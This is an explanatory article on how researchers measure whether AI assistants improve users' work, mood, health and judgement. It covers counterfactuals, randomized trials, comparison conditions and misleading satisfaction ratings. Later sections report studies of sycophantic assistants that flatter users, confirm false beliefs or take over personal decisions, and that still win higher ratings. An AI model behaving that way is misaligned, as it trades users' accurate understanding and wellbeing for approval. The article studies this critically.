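# Measuring whether AI assistants leave their users better off than having no assistant

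## The comparison being made and four ways to measure "better off"

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a product that uses a large language model to answer questions, give advice or do tasks for a person. Test scores describe the model, and ratings describe what a user thought of a reply. A separate line of research, using methods from economics, medicine and psychology, estimates how a user's work, mood, health or finances differ from what they would have been without the assistant. Researchers make these estimates by giving out access at random, paying users to stop for a while, following people for weeks or months, and asking what payment they would accept to go without the assistant.

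Joan, an invented user, runs the office of a small building firm. She uses an assistant to draft customer quotes, answer questions about tax forms and suggest dinners. She gives its replies a thumbs-up and tells her friends that it saves her hours. The thumbs-up shows that she liked the replies. Her claim about hours compares her week with an imagined one in which she did the same job without an assistant, and people can badly misjudge how long that would have taken. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Of these physicians, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but the study found no overall link between a physician's impression and the measured change.

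### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) for the same person's outcome, over the same period, without it. The effect of the assistant on Joan is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Since Joan uses the assistant, a researcher can observe her Y(1) but not her Y(0), the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits this framework to the statistician Donald Rubin and calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes for one person the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

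Joan could try to get round this by stopping for a week and comparing. According to Holland, that works only if the outcome without the assistant doesn't depend on when she measures it, and her earlier use doesn't affect the later measurement. A light switch meets both conditions well enough, but Joan's work probably doesn't, because quotes pile up in spring and she may be out of practice at writing them after a year with the assistant. There is some evidence that such effects do last. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after they were free to go back, they still reported less loneliness than a comparison group that had stopped for a single day.

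The alternative is to learn about Joan's missing outcome from other people, and the choice of people matters a great deal. The table below gives invented figures for six office managers and lists both outcomes for each, which no real study could do.

| Person | Free hours a week without, Y(0) | Free hours a week with, Y(1) | Effect | Uses an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 20 | 23 | +3 | Yes |
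| Ahmed | 18 | 19 | +1 | Yes |
| Lena | 16 | 15 | −1 | Yes |
| Tom | 9 | 11 | +2 | No |
| Grace | 8 | 9 | +1 | No |
| Piet | 7 | 7 | 0 | No |
| Average | 13 | 14 | +1 | |

The assistant gives these people one extra free hour a week on average. A survey would suggest something far larger. It would record 19 free hours for the average user (Joan, Ahmed and Lena, with the assistant) and 8 for the average non-user (Tom, Grace and Piet, without it), a gap of 11 hours. Ten of those hours have nothing to do with the assistant. Joan, Ahmed and Lena would have averaged 18 free hours anyway, perhaps because people with slack in their week have time to try new tools. In general:

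observed gap = average effect on users + (users' average without the assistant − non-users' average without it)

In this example, the split is 11 = 1 + 10. Holland derives the same split for the case where the effect is equal for everyone. The term in brackets is selection, and a bigger survey doesn't remove it. Surveying six million people with the same pattern would give the same 11 hours, with more confidence.

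Random assignment removes the term on average. Suppose a researcher draws three of the six names from a hat, gives those three people the assistant and keeps it from the others. Joan's spare time cannot influence the draw. If it picks Ahmed, Lena and Piet, the assisted group averages 13.7 free hours and the others average 12.3, so the estimate is 1.3 hours, close to the true effect of one hour. There are twenty possible draws, and their estimates average exactly one hour. A single draw can still mislead. Drawing Joan, Ahmed and Lena reproduces the false estimate of 11 hours, and the opposite draw gives −9, which would mean the assistant takes away nine free hours. Misleading draws are common with only six people, so real trials enrol hundreds to make them rare.

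The method estimates only the average effect. Lena loses an hour a week by using her assistant, but a perfectly run trial would still show an average gain of one hour. Holland points out that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully researchers estimate it. The calculation also assumes that Joan's assistant doesn't affect Tom's week, which may not be true if they share an office.

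### How to read a trial's result

Participants in a trial don't always use the tool they are assigned. In a trial at UCLA that Lobentanzer describes, researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Those with a scribe used it in only about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it. Comparing only the physicians who used a scribe with the control group would reintroduce selection bias, because those physicians chose to use it. Trials therefore report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people kept to their assignment. For one of the scribes, Nabla, the result was 9.5% less time per note.

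That figure mixes visits with the scribe and visits without it. If Nabla changed nothing in the visits where it was off, a 9.5% saving overall implies a saving of about 30% where it ran. That assumption may not hold if, for instance, a physician who saves time in one visit writes fuller notes in a later visit without the scribe. A hospital deciding whether to buy licences needs the overall figure, because its own staff will also leave the tool off in some visits. The figure for visits where the scribe ran is more relevant to a physician who intends to use it every day. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for this kind of study, recommends that researchers report the two separately.

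A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. If researchers repeated a trial many times and built a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for Nabla ran from a 17.2% saving to a 1.8% saving. For the other scribe, Microsoft's DAX, the estimate was a 1.7% saving, and the interval ran from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% loss. That range includes both a useful saving and a modest loss, so the result doesn't prove that DAX has no effect.

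Loneliness has no natural unit the way time does, and two questionnaires may score it on quite different scales. Researchers therefore divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome to begin with. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. That is a small shift for one person, though it could still matter across a large population. The same change in points looks bigger in SD units when the people in a group are similar than when they are mixed, so it helps to see the original units as well.

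The last term is attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement. Of the 625 people in the same trial, 500 completed the survey at the end of the two weeks. The completion rate was 86% among those who had to stop for two weeks and 74% in the one-day group. Bonuses may explain part of the difference, since the first group could earn $80 and the second $5.71. Uneven losses can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The trial understated the benefit of stopping if the loneliest members of the one-day group left, because the rest looked less lonely than the full group would have, and overstated it if contented members left.

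The researchers' main analysis assumes that the answers they collected are enough to account for who dropped out, an assumption nobody can fully check. A second analysis, which gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts, produced similar estimates. Even specialists can easily get the direction of dropout bias wrong. If control participants quit because they find the tasks hardest, the remaining controls are the stronger ones, which would shrink the apparent effect of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this example but says that the departures inflate the effect.

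### Four measures of being better off

So far Y has stood for free hours, but it could stand for any outcome, and a trial can get every step above right while measuring something that hardly matters to its participants. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into hedonist theories (pleasure and the absence of pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective-list theories (having certain goods, such as knowledge or friendship, whether or not one asked for them). *How can measures of subjective well-being be used to inform public policy?*, by Dolan and White, offers policymakers much the same options. Survey researchers also distinguish how people feel from how they judge their lives on reflection. This gives four measures for a study of assistants: what the user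 prefers, how the user feels, how the user judges life as a whole, and what happens to the user.

Economists usually begin with preference. If Joan keeps paying her subscription, or turns down money to cancel it, she evidently prefers life with the assistant. The smallest payment she would take to give it up for a month, called her willingness to accept, measures the strength of that preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach became popular because pleasure is hard to observe and harder to compare between people, while choices are observable and money provides a scale.

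The main objection is that people can want things that do them no good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, and anyone who skips a dose suffers. The drug is free and never runs out, so takers can satisfy the craving every day of their lives, but it is hard to see what they have gained. People may also choose without understanding the alternatives. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood turns down work as a cook or gardener because he cannot picture it. A long-time user of an assistant could be in either position. Joan's price also raises a statistical worry, because it is her own estimate of Y(1) − Y(0) and so rests on the same guesswork about the missing week as her remark about saved hours.

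Feelings are the measure closest to hedonism. Researchers ask about mood, anxiety or loneliness over a short period, sometimes once a day by phone, so that memory distorts the answers less. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they in fact write nothing. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. An assistant that praised every quote Joan wrote might lift her mood for months while the firm lost work. Feelings also don't always change together. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up assistants grew less lonely, but their general emotional state showed no detectable change.

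One way to measure "better off" is to ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to raise wellbeing, recommends the question "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10, as the most suitable single measure, though not an ideal one. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, adds what it calls eudaimonia, meaning whether people find what they do worthwhile and feel competent and autonomous.

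Each person makes these judgements by their own standard, which may be low or may shift. The sheltered monk could honestly answer 9. Joan may feel more competent because her office sends out polished quotes every day, even if she could no longer write one herself. The satisfaction question also covers her marriage, her knees and her mortgage, so a tool for office work would need a large effect to change her answer noticeably.

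The remaining measure ignores Joan's opinions and records outcomes such as her pay, health, skills and hours. An outsider can verify these outcomes, and a product cannot improve them just by flattering her. Critics call objective lists like this one élitist because they count something as good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants it. If the assistant saves Joan three hours and her employer fills them with more quotes, the result would count as a gain on a productivity measure, but Joan might reasonably disagree.

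Someone must also decide which direction of change counts as better. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that randomized access to a health chatbot, found less prescribing in categories where overuse is well documented, and more diagnostic testing. That is an improvement if the main problem was overtreatment. But physicians also said that patients who had consulted the chatbot were less inclined to follow instructions, and the study does not assess whether welfare rose or fell overall.

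Suppose, impossibly, that a researcher could watch Joan live the same three months twice. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Is Joan better off with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: payment she would require to stop | (a price compares the two directly) | $60 a week | Yes |
| Feelings: lonely evenings in a fortnight | 3 | 5 | No |
| Judgement: life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7 | 7 | No change |
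| What happens: free hours a week | 20 | 23 | Yes |
| What happens: quotes priced correctly unaided, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | No |

These entries don't contradict each other. Joan used to ring her sister for recipes and ask the site foreman about prices, and now she asks the assistant. She saves time but loses those conversations and a little of her skill, and she would hate to give the assistant up. There is no agreed way to weigh loneliness against free time, so if a researcher reports only one row, the choice of row determines whether Joan counts as better off.

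Measures also disagree in studies of real people. When the two weeks without assistants ended, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in competence or autonomy between the people who had stopped for that long and the one-day group. Two weeks later, the first group reported more of both, by about 0.18 SD each, so the result depended on when the researchers measured as well as what they measured. Researchers can commit themselves in advance, as this team did by registering its predictions about loneliness and emotional state before collecting the data. Readers therefore know that one prediction succeeded and the other failed. Without that record, the team could easily have published the loneliness result and left out the rest.

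### Two questions that sound similar

How capable a model is differs from how much it helps a person, and one experiment measures both. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reanalyses ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone, then saw the reply of one of two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, so the estimated effect of the assistance on the workers' scores is 21 percentage points.

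Workers scored 61% alone and 85% with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o scored 88% by itself, so the workers sometimes overruled a correct answer. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions for models, would have measured only the 88%. That doesn't show how much the model helps people, which depends on how well they do without it, and a worker who already scored 88% unaided would have had much less to gain. A better score on a physics question also doesn't show whether anybody's life improved.

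The other related question is whether a new version of an assistant is better than the old one. Companies can answer it with a randomized experiment in which half the users get the new version, half keep the old, and the company compares the two groups. This estimates Y(new) − Y(old), which doesn't include Y(0), the outcome with no assistant. Suppose users' life satisfaction would average 6.9 with no assistant, and that it averages 6.5 with the old version and 6.7 with the new. The company would correctly record an improvement of 0.2 and release the new version, even though it leaves users 0.2 below where they would have been with no assistant.

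Loose vocabulary makes this mistake easier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the popular term "uplift" sometimes means a gain in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for changes in model performance between versions. The word also implies an improvement. A "treatment effect", the average difference in an outcome that the assistant causes, can be positive, negative or zero. As Holland insists, a treatment effect has no meaning until the researcher says what the treatment is being compared with.

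## What the assistant is compared with

Suppose a customer disputes the tax on an invoice and Joan has to write back. The letter takes her 15 minutes with her assistant. She would need 45 minutes if she worked from memory and a folder of old letters, so the assistant saves 30 minutes by that comparison. But Joan never worked that way. Before she had an assistant, she searched the web and phoned the firm's accountant, and a letter like this took her 25 minutes. Compared with that, the assistant saves 10 minutes. If her subscription lapsed tomorrow, she would probably switch to a free rival product and finish in 17 minutes, so her assistant saves 2 minutes compared with the rival.

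The letter and the assistant are the same in each comparison, and all three figures are correct. The seller could truthfully advertise the 30 minutes. Joan's employer wants the 10-minute figure to see whether the office gained anything by moving from search to AI. Joan should look at the 2-minute figure when deciding whether to renew.

### Seven meanings of "no assistant"

A comparison condition is what study participants without the assistant have or do instead. Seven such conditions matter for reading research on assistants.

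| Comparison condition | What people have without the assistant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help at all | Only their own knowledge and skill | How much does the assistant add to an unaided person? |
| Usual help | Whatever they would normally turn to, such as a search engine, a colleague or a doctor | Does the assistant improve on what people already do? |
| A rival assistant | Another AI product | Which product is better? |
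| The same assistant, used for something else | The same product, but on an unrelated topic | Does this particular use matter, beyond the experience of talking to a chatbot? |
| Temporary loss | Their old methods, after long use of an assistant | What happens if current users stop now? |
| Never having had one | Their old methods, still in practice | What has taking up the assistant done for its users? |
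| A world where nobody has one | Their old methods, among other people who also lack assistants | What has the technology done to everyone together? |

Having the control group use the same assistant for something else works a little like a placebo. In a UK trial of personal advice, for example, the control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. Both groups got the novelty and the company, so any difference between them should come from the advice. But this design also subtracts any benefit of chatting itself, which some users may value. If a chat about anything cheers people up, both groups improve and the trial shows no effect.

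Researchers can easily confuse losing an assistant temporarily with never having had one. If a researcher pays Joan to stop using her assistant this week, her letter may take 35 minutes, 20 more than with the assistant, because she is out of practice and no longer knows which tax pages to trust. An office manager who has never had an assistant does the same job in 25 minutes, so adopting one would save only 10. Treating the 20 minutes measured in the trial as Joan's gain from adopting the assistant would double the true figure.

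*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a pilot study, looked at undergraduates who already used AI. Some of them reported anxiety and uncertainty when the researchers reduced its help. Among students who wrote without AI, confidence in their writing varied a good deal with how much they normally relied on AI. The sample was too small to estimate the size of the effect, but the suggestion to measure people's habits before taking the tool away seems sensible.

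Comparing people with and without an assistant can't show what would happen if nobody had one, because Joan's customers may expect letters sooner once every other firm sends them sooner.

### Comparisons with search and other usual help

People without an AI assistant can usually get medical help in other ways. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), later published in Nature Medicine, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. They asked each participant what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do next, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever methods they would ordinarily use at home.

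The team also ran the models on the scenarios with no human involved. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but did clearly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If the assisted participants named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

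For these scenarios and models, people who consulted a chatbot did no better than people who did what they normally would. Much of the loss happened in the conversation, when participants left out symptoms or didn't choose the right condition after the model mentioned it. The trial had no group that answered from memory, and the assisted participants may well have done better than such a group, so the result doesn't mean that the models were useless.

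The answer also depends on the kind of task. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research a debated topic, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would gain fewer new arguments and reason less critically about them, but they found no significant difference in either. If they had studied only chatbot users, they would have credited the chatbot with every new argument, even though the search group shows that people can also pick up new arguments from an ordinary search.

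The chatbot in that study replaced search. Other trials give people an assistant in addition to search, which is closer to how most people use one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 beginners through eight weeks of laboratory work. All of them could use the web, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Models of this kind had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Yet only 5.2% of the people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the web alone.

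Too few people finished for the trial to show much about whether models affect completion. The 95% interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Over the eight weeks, participants without models grew more convinced that a model would have helped them, and those with models grew less convinced that it had, though neither group had experienced the other condition.

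Some participants who are given an assistant as well as web access use the assistant instead of the web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for safety evaluations, records a warning from people who run such studies that participants with AI may neglect the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models ran fewer searches than the control group. The estimated effect therefore includes anything they missed by searching less, which is reasonable if users at home also search less when they have an assistant.

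### Comparison groups that have AI too

Some researchers deliberately let the control group use AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested an AI agent made by their employer, Microsoft. An agent is an assistant that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and this one works inside Entra, which companies use to control who may log in to what. The researchers recruited 162 experienced freelance administrators and gave them four tasks involving login rules, such as identifying which standard security rules a company had failed to set up. Both groups could search the web and use any other AI tool, but only the treatment group saw the agent's suggestions.

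Administrators scored an average of 2.66 points out of 4 with the agent and 1.80 without it, a gain of 48%. Those with the agent took about 40 minutes and those without it about 62, a difference of 35%. The paper also reports a 43% time saving, which adjusts for the lower accuracy of the group without the agent. The researchers estimated how long that group would have needed to match the other group's accuracy, and used that longer time in the comparison.

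These figures describe what the agent adds to the tools that freelance administrators already have. Bono and colleagues say this plainly when describing their method, but their introduction says the control group worked "unaided", which would mislead a reader who stopped there. Participants could earn up to $85 for being fast and accurate, so those in the control group had a good reason to open a general chatbot. A company that already pays for one can use the 48% as a rough guide to what the agent would add, at least on the four kinds of task Microsoft designed it for. A company with no AI would probably gain more, but the trial can't show how much more.

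Some studies compare an assistant only with another assistant. For *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 US adults to take part through the Google Health app. Some got one of two versions of an agent that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment step by step, and the control group got a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and patients who used the agents more often felt prepared. These results can help a company choose between designs, but they don't show whether the agent or the control chatbot prepares patients better than writing down a few questions themselves. Patients also answered the survey right after the conversation, before their appointment, so their answers don't show how prepared they turned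 out to be.

In other trials, the control group uses AI against the researchers' wishes, which methodologists call contamination. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One interviewee contrasted these trials with drug trials, where control patients probably can't obtain the drug. A participant who is supposed to work without a chatbot can open one in another browser tab.

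*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) shows how researchers can estimate how many people in the control group used AI. During the task, 31% of the control group left the experiment's web page. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the group, and for another 7% they saw the word count jump as if someone had pasted in a block of text. They concluded that about 13% had used AI, and that the two groups differed in AI use by about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If AI helps everyone who uses it equally, a true gain of 10 points on the task would appear as a gap of only 7 points between the groups.

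The researchers call their estimates conservative relative to a world in which the control group had no access, and they are right about that comparison. But an employer whose staff already use free chatbots without telling anyone might want to know what buying licences would add. For that question, a control group that also uses free chatbots fairly represents the office before the purchase. Chatbot use in the control group distorts the first comparison but belongs in the second, so researchers need to choose the comparison condition before they decide whom to exclude.

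### A four-week trial in which everyone had a chatbot

A "control" group may still use an assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for 28 days. The researchers told everyone to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three choices of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they wished). The paper labels text and free choice of topic as the controls, but every group used a chatbot.

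Over the four weeks, loneliness fell slightly across the conditions, and people socialized a little less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT made people less lonely. To find out, they would have needed similar people who answered the same questionnaires over the same month without a chatbot.

The design can show whether one way of using ChatGPT has different effects from another. At equal daily use, people assigned to either voice mode ended up slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, and those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely. Adjusting for daily use weakens even this evidence, because the assigned mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. The average was 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The analysis therefore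 compares a text user who spent six minutes a day, which is long for text, with a voice user for whom six minutes was ordinary. They may differ in other ways, and random assignment no longer guarantees that such differences average out.

The trial's best-known finding, that heavier users were lonelier and socialized less, is even weaker evidence of an effect, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily five minutes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who has a bad month may both talk to ChatGPT more and end up lonelier. So although the trial was randomized, this finding has the same selection problem as the survey of office managers. It is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly varies how much people use a chatbot, or whether they use one at all.

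### Why the comparison drifts

Even a carefully chosen comparison condition goes out of date. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over older tools, some of which people once called AI too.

Drift can change a trial's result even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose 100 control participants deal with Joan's letter using whatever help they like. In the first year, 80 of them search the web and ring an accountant, which takes 25 minutes, and 20 use a rival assistant, which takes 17. They average 23.4 minutes, so an assistant that does the job in 15 saves 8.4. A few years later, 20 search and ring an accountant and 80 use a rival, so the average drops to 18.6 minutes and the saving to 3.6. Someone comparing the two trials might think the assistant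 had got worse, although it still takes 15 minutes.

Two surveys show AI use growing in the United States. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half ever used one as of February 2026, up from a third in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, a survey from Elon University, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Weekly users can't outnumber people who ever use the same thing, so the two surveys probably differ in what they count or whom they reach.

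People who never use chatbots are still easy to find, but they are becoming less like everyone else. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most non-users are not interested and have no plans to start soon. Non-use is also more common among older people, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026). If a trial recruited only people who had never used an assistant, its participants would be older and less interested in assistants than the people who had started using them. In some occupations, researchers struggle to find anyone willing to work without an assistant. METR (2026), a research organization that runs trials with software developers, found that a growing share of developers would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay.

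"Usual help" in 2026 also includes a good deal of AI that the user never chose, even for people who avoid chatbots. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 60% of US adults read these summaries, while 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. Email programs and word processors offer to draft text, and the accountant Joan used to ring may now be asking an assistant too.

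Researchers can respond by keeping the comparison fixed. Hong and colleagues gave their participants laptops and blocked language models on both the devices and the network, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI, all of them occasionally. A fixed comparison lets researchers see how much assistants have improved, but each year it describes fewer people's real alternatives. Updating the comparison keeps it current but hides how much has changed in total. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues likened this to the frog in slowly heating water, because each new assistant looks only a little better than the last comparison.

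Researchers can avoid choosing between the two comparisons by running both, though this requires more participants. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that coaches people in judging online health information. One group got a plain page of links, a second got the same kind of page with an AI summary on top, which the researchers call "now a de facto standard", and a third got the links, the summary and the coach. The scores don't show whether ordinary summaries help, because the researchers deliberately used summaries with wrong answers to identify people who relied on them. With ordinary summaries, the same design could measure what the coach adds to search as it is now, by comparison with the summary group, and to search as it used to be, by comparison with the group given only links.

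An easier remedy is to describe the comparison fully. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend naming the tool or way of working that the assistant displaces. The claim "saves 8 minutes a letter" stops being true as habits change, unless it adds "compared with a web search and a call to the accountant". With that addition, a reader who now uses a rival assistant can see that the claim no longer applies.

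## Satisfaction ratings and how they mislead

A trial with a well-described comparison costs money and takes weeks. A company can get an answer sooner, and almost for free, by asking its users. When Joan clicks the thumbs-up under a draft quote, the company immediately learns that she liked it.

Ratings take a few common forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a reply or a whole conversation as good or bad. A score, perhaps from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100, also records how strongly the user feels. In a pairwise choice, the user sees two replies side by side and picks the better one, so they don't have to decide what a score of 5 means. Many companies also count how often people come back, which serves as an implicit rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a new model to a small number of users before release and looks at their thumbs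 ratings, side-by-side choices and usage.

Ratings also shape the assistant, because developers can reward a model during training for the kind of reply that users rate highly. They often do this with a preference model, a second model that learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer. If users give high ratings to something that does them no good, the next version may do more of it.

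### The argument for using ratings

A company that treats high ratings as evidence that users are better off relies on four premises:

1. Users can tell whether a reply helped them.
2. Their ratings report that, and not some other quality of the reply.
3. People who leave ratings resemble people who don't.
4. What helps a user now also helps later.

All four are plausible for simple jobs. If Joan asks for a customer letter in English and gets one in Portuguese, she notices immediately and clicks the thumbs-down. Other users would do the same, and Joan won't change her mind next month. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

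Suppose Joan has quarrelled with her sister over who should look after their father, and she asks the assistant who was in the right. She can't check the answer, or compare it with what a friend would have said or what she would have concluded herself after a night's sleep. People misjudge AI's help even in work they know well. Software developers have misjudged its effect on their own speed, and a family quarrel offers much less feedback than code does.

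### When users can't see the harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude that could undermine a user's judgement. They looked for three risks: the assistant confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user to adopt, and taking over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message in a courtship. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to grade the conversations and checked a set of those grades against human ones. Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

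The team studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so kinder ratings for some subjects, such as relationships, than for others, such as code, don't fully explain it.

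Not every risk leads to harm, so the researchers also searched the transcripts for signs that harm had followed. Some users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. These conversations also had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant wrote and then regretting it.

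This is probably because only the second group knew something had gone wrong. The researchers identified many of those cases by the regret users expressed, and someone who regrets a conversation will naturally rate it badly. A user who has become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him doesn't regret the conversation yet.

These figures don't prove that people prefer replies that undermine their judgement, because each rating covers a whole conversation and the users never saw a more careful reply to the same message. An experiment can test for that preference by showing users both kinds of reply.

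In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is in the wrong. Participants imagined being the person the forum had voted against, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

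Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Flattery also made them less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many probably believed they had received the outside opinion they wanted.

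It is harder to say whether flattery left them worse off. In the imagined disputes, the forum's vote gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the live conversations, nobody knows who was right, and a person who stops apologising for things that weren't her fault may be better off. The alternative to flattery was also rather harsh. The researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Some participants may have marked it down for being unfair to them. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

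### What a rating measures besides help

A second comparison in one of the imagined-dispute experiments showed that quality ratings partly measured what participants thought of the source. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had generated all the replies and the wording was identical. Participants rated the quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they thought a person was the author. But the supposed author made no detectable difference to how far the reply changed their view of the dispute or their willingness to make amends.

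Pairwise choices have a similar problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One chatbot was flattering, one was neutral and one was challenging. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

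Participants who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to give as a reason that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood may well matter to people, and a company could reasonably decide to offer it, but it would be wrong to treat the 54.6% as a vote on the quality of the advice.

### Who leaves a rating

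Most users have no reason to rate a reply, so those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations in a day, each with a different user, and helps in 9,000 of them. If 1% of the users it helped leave a thumbs-up and 10% of the others leave a thumbs-down, the company receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the conversations helped.

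The company now adds a cheerful pop-up asking for feedback, and the response rate among satisfied users triples to 3%. The company receives 270 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so the positive share rises to 73% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Halving the number of failures without adding the pop-up would have raised the share to only 66%.

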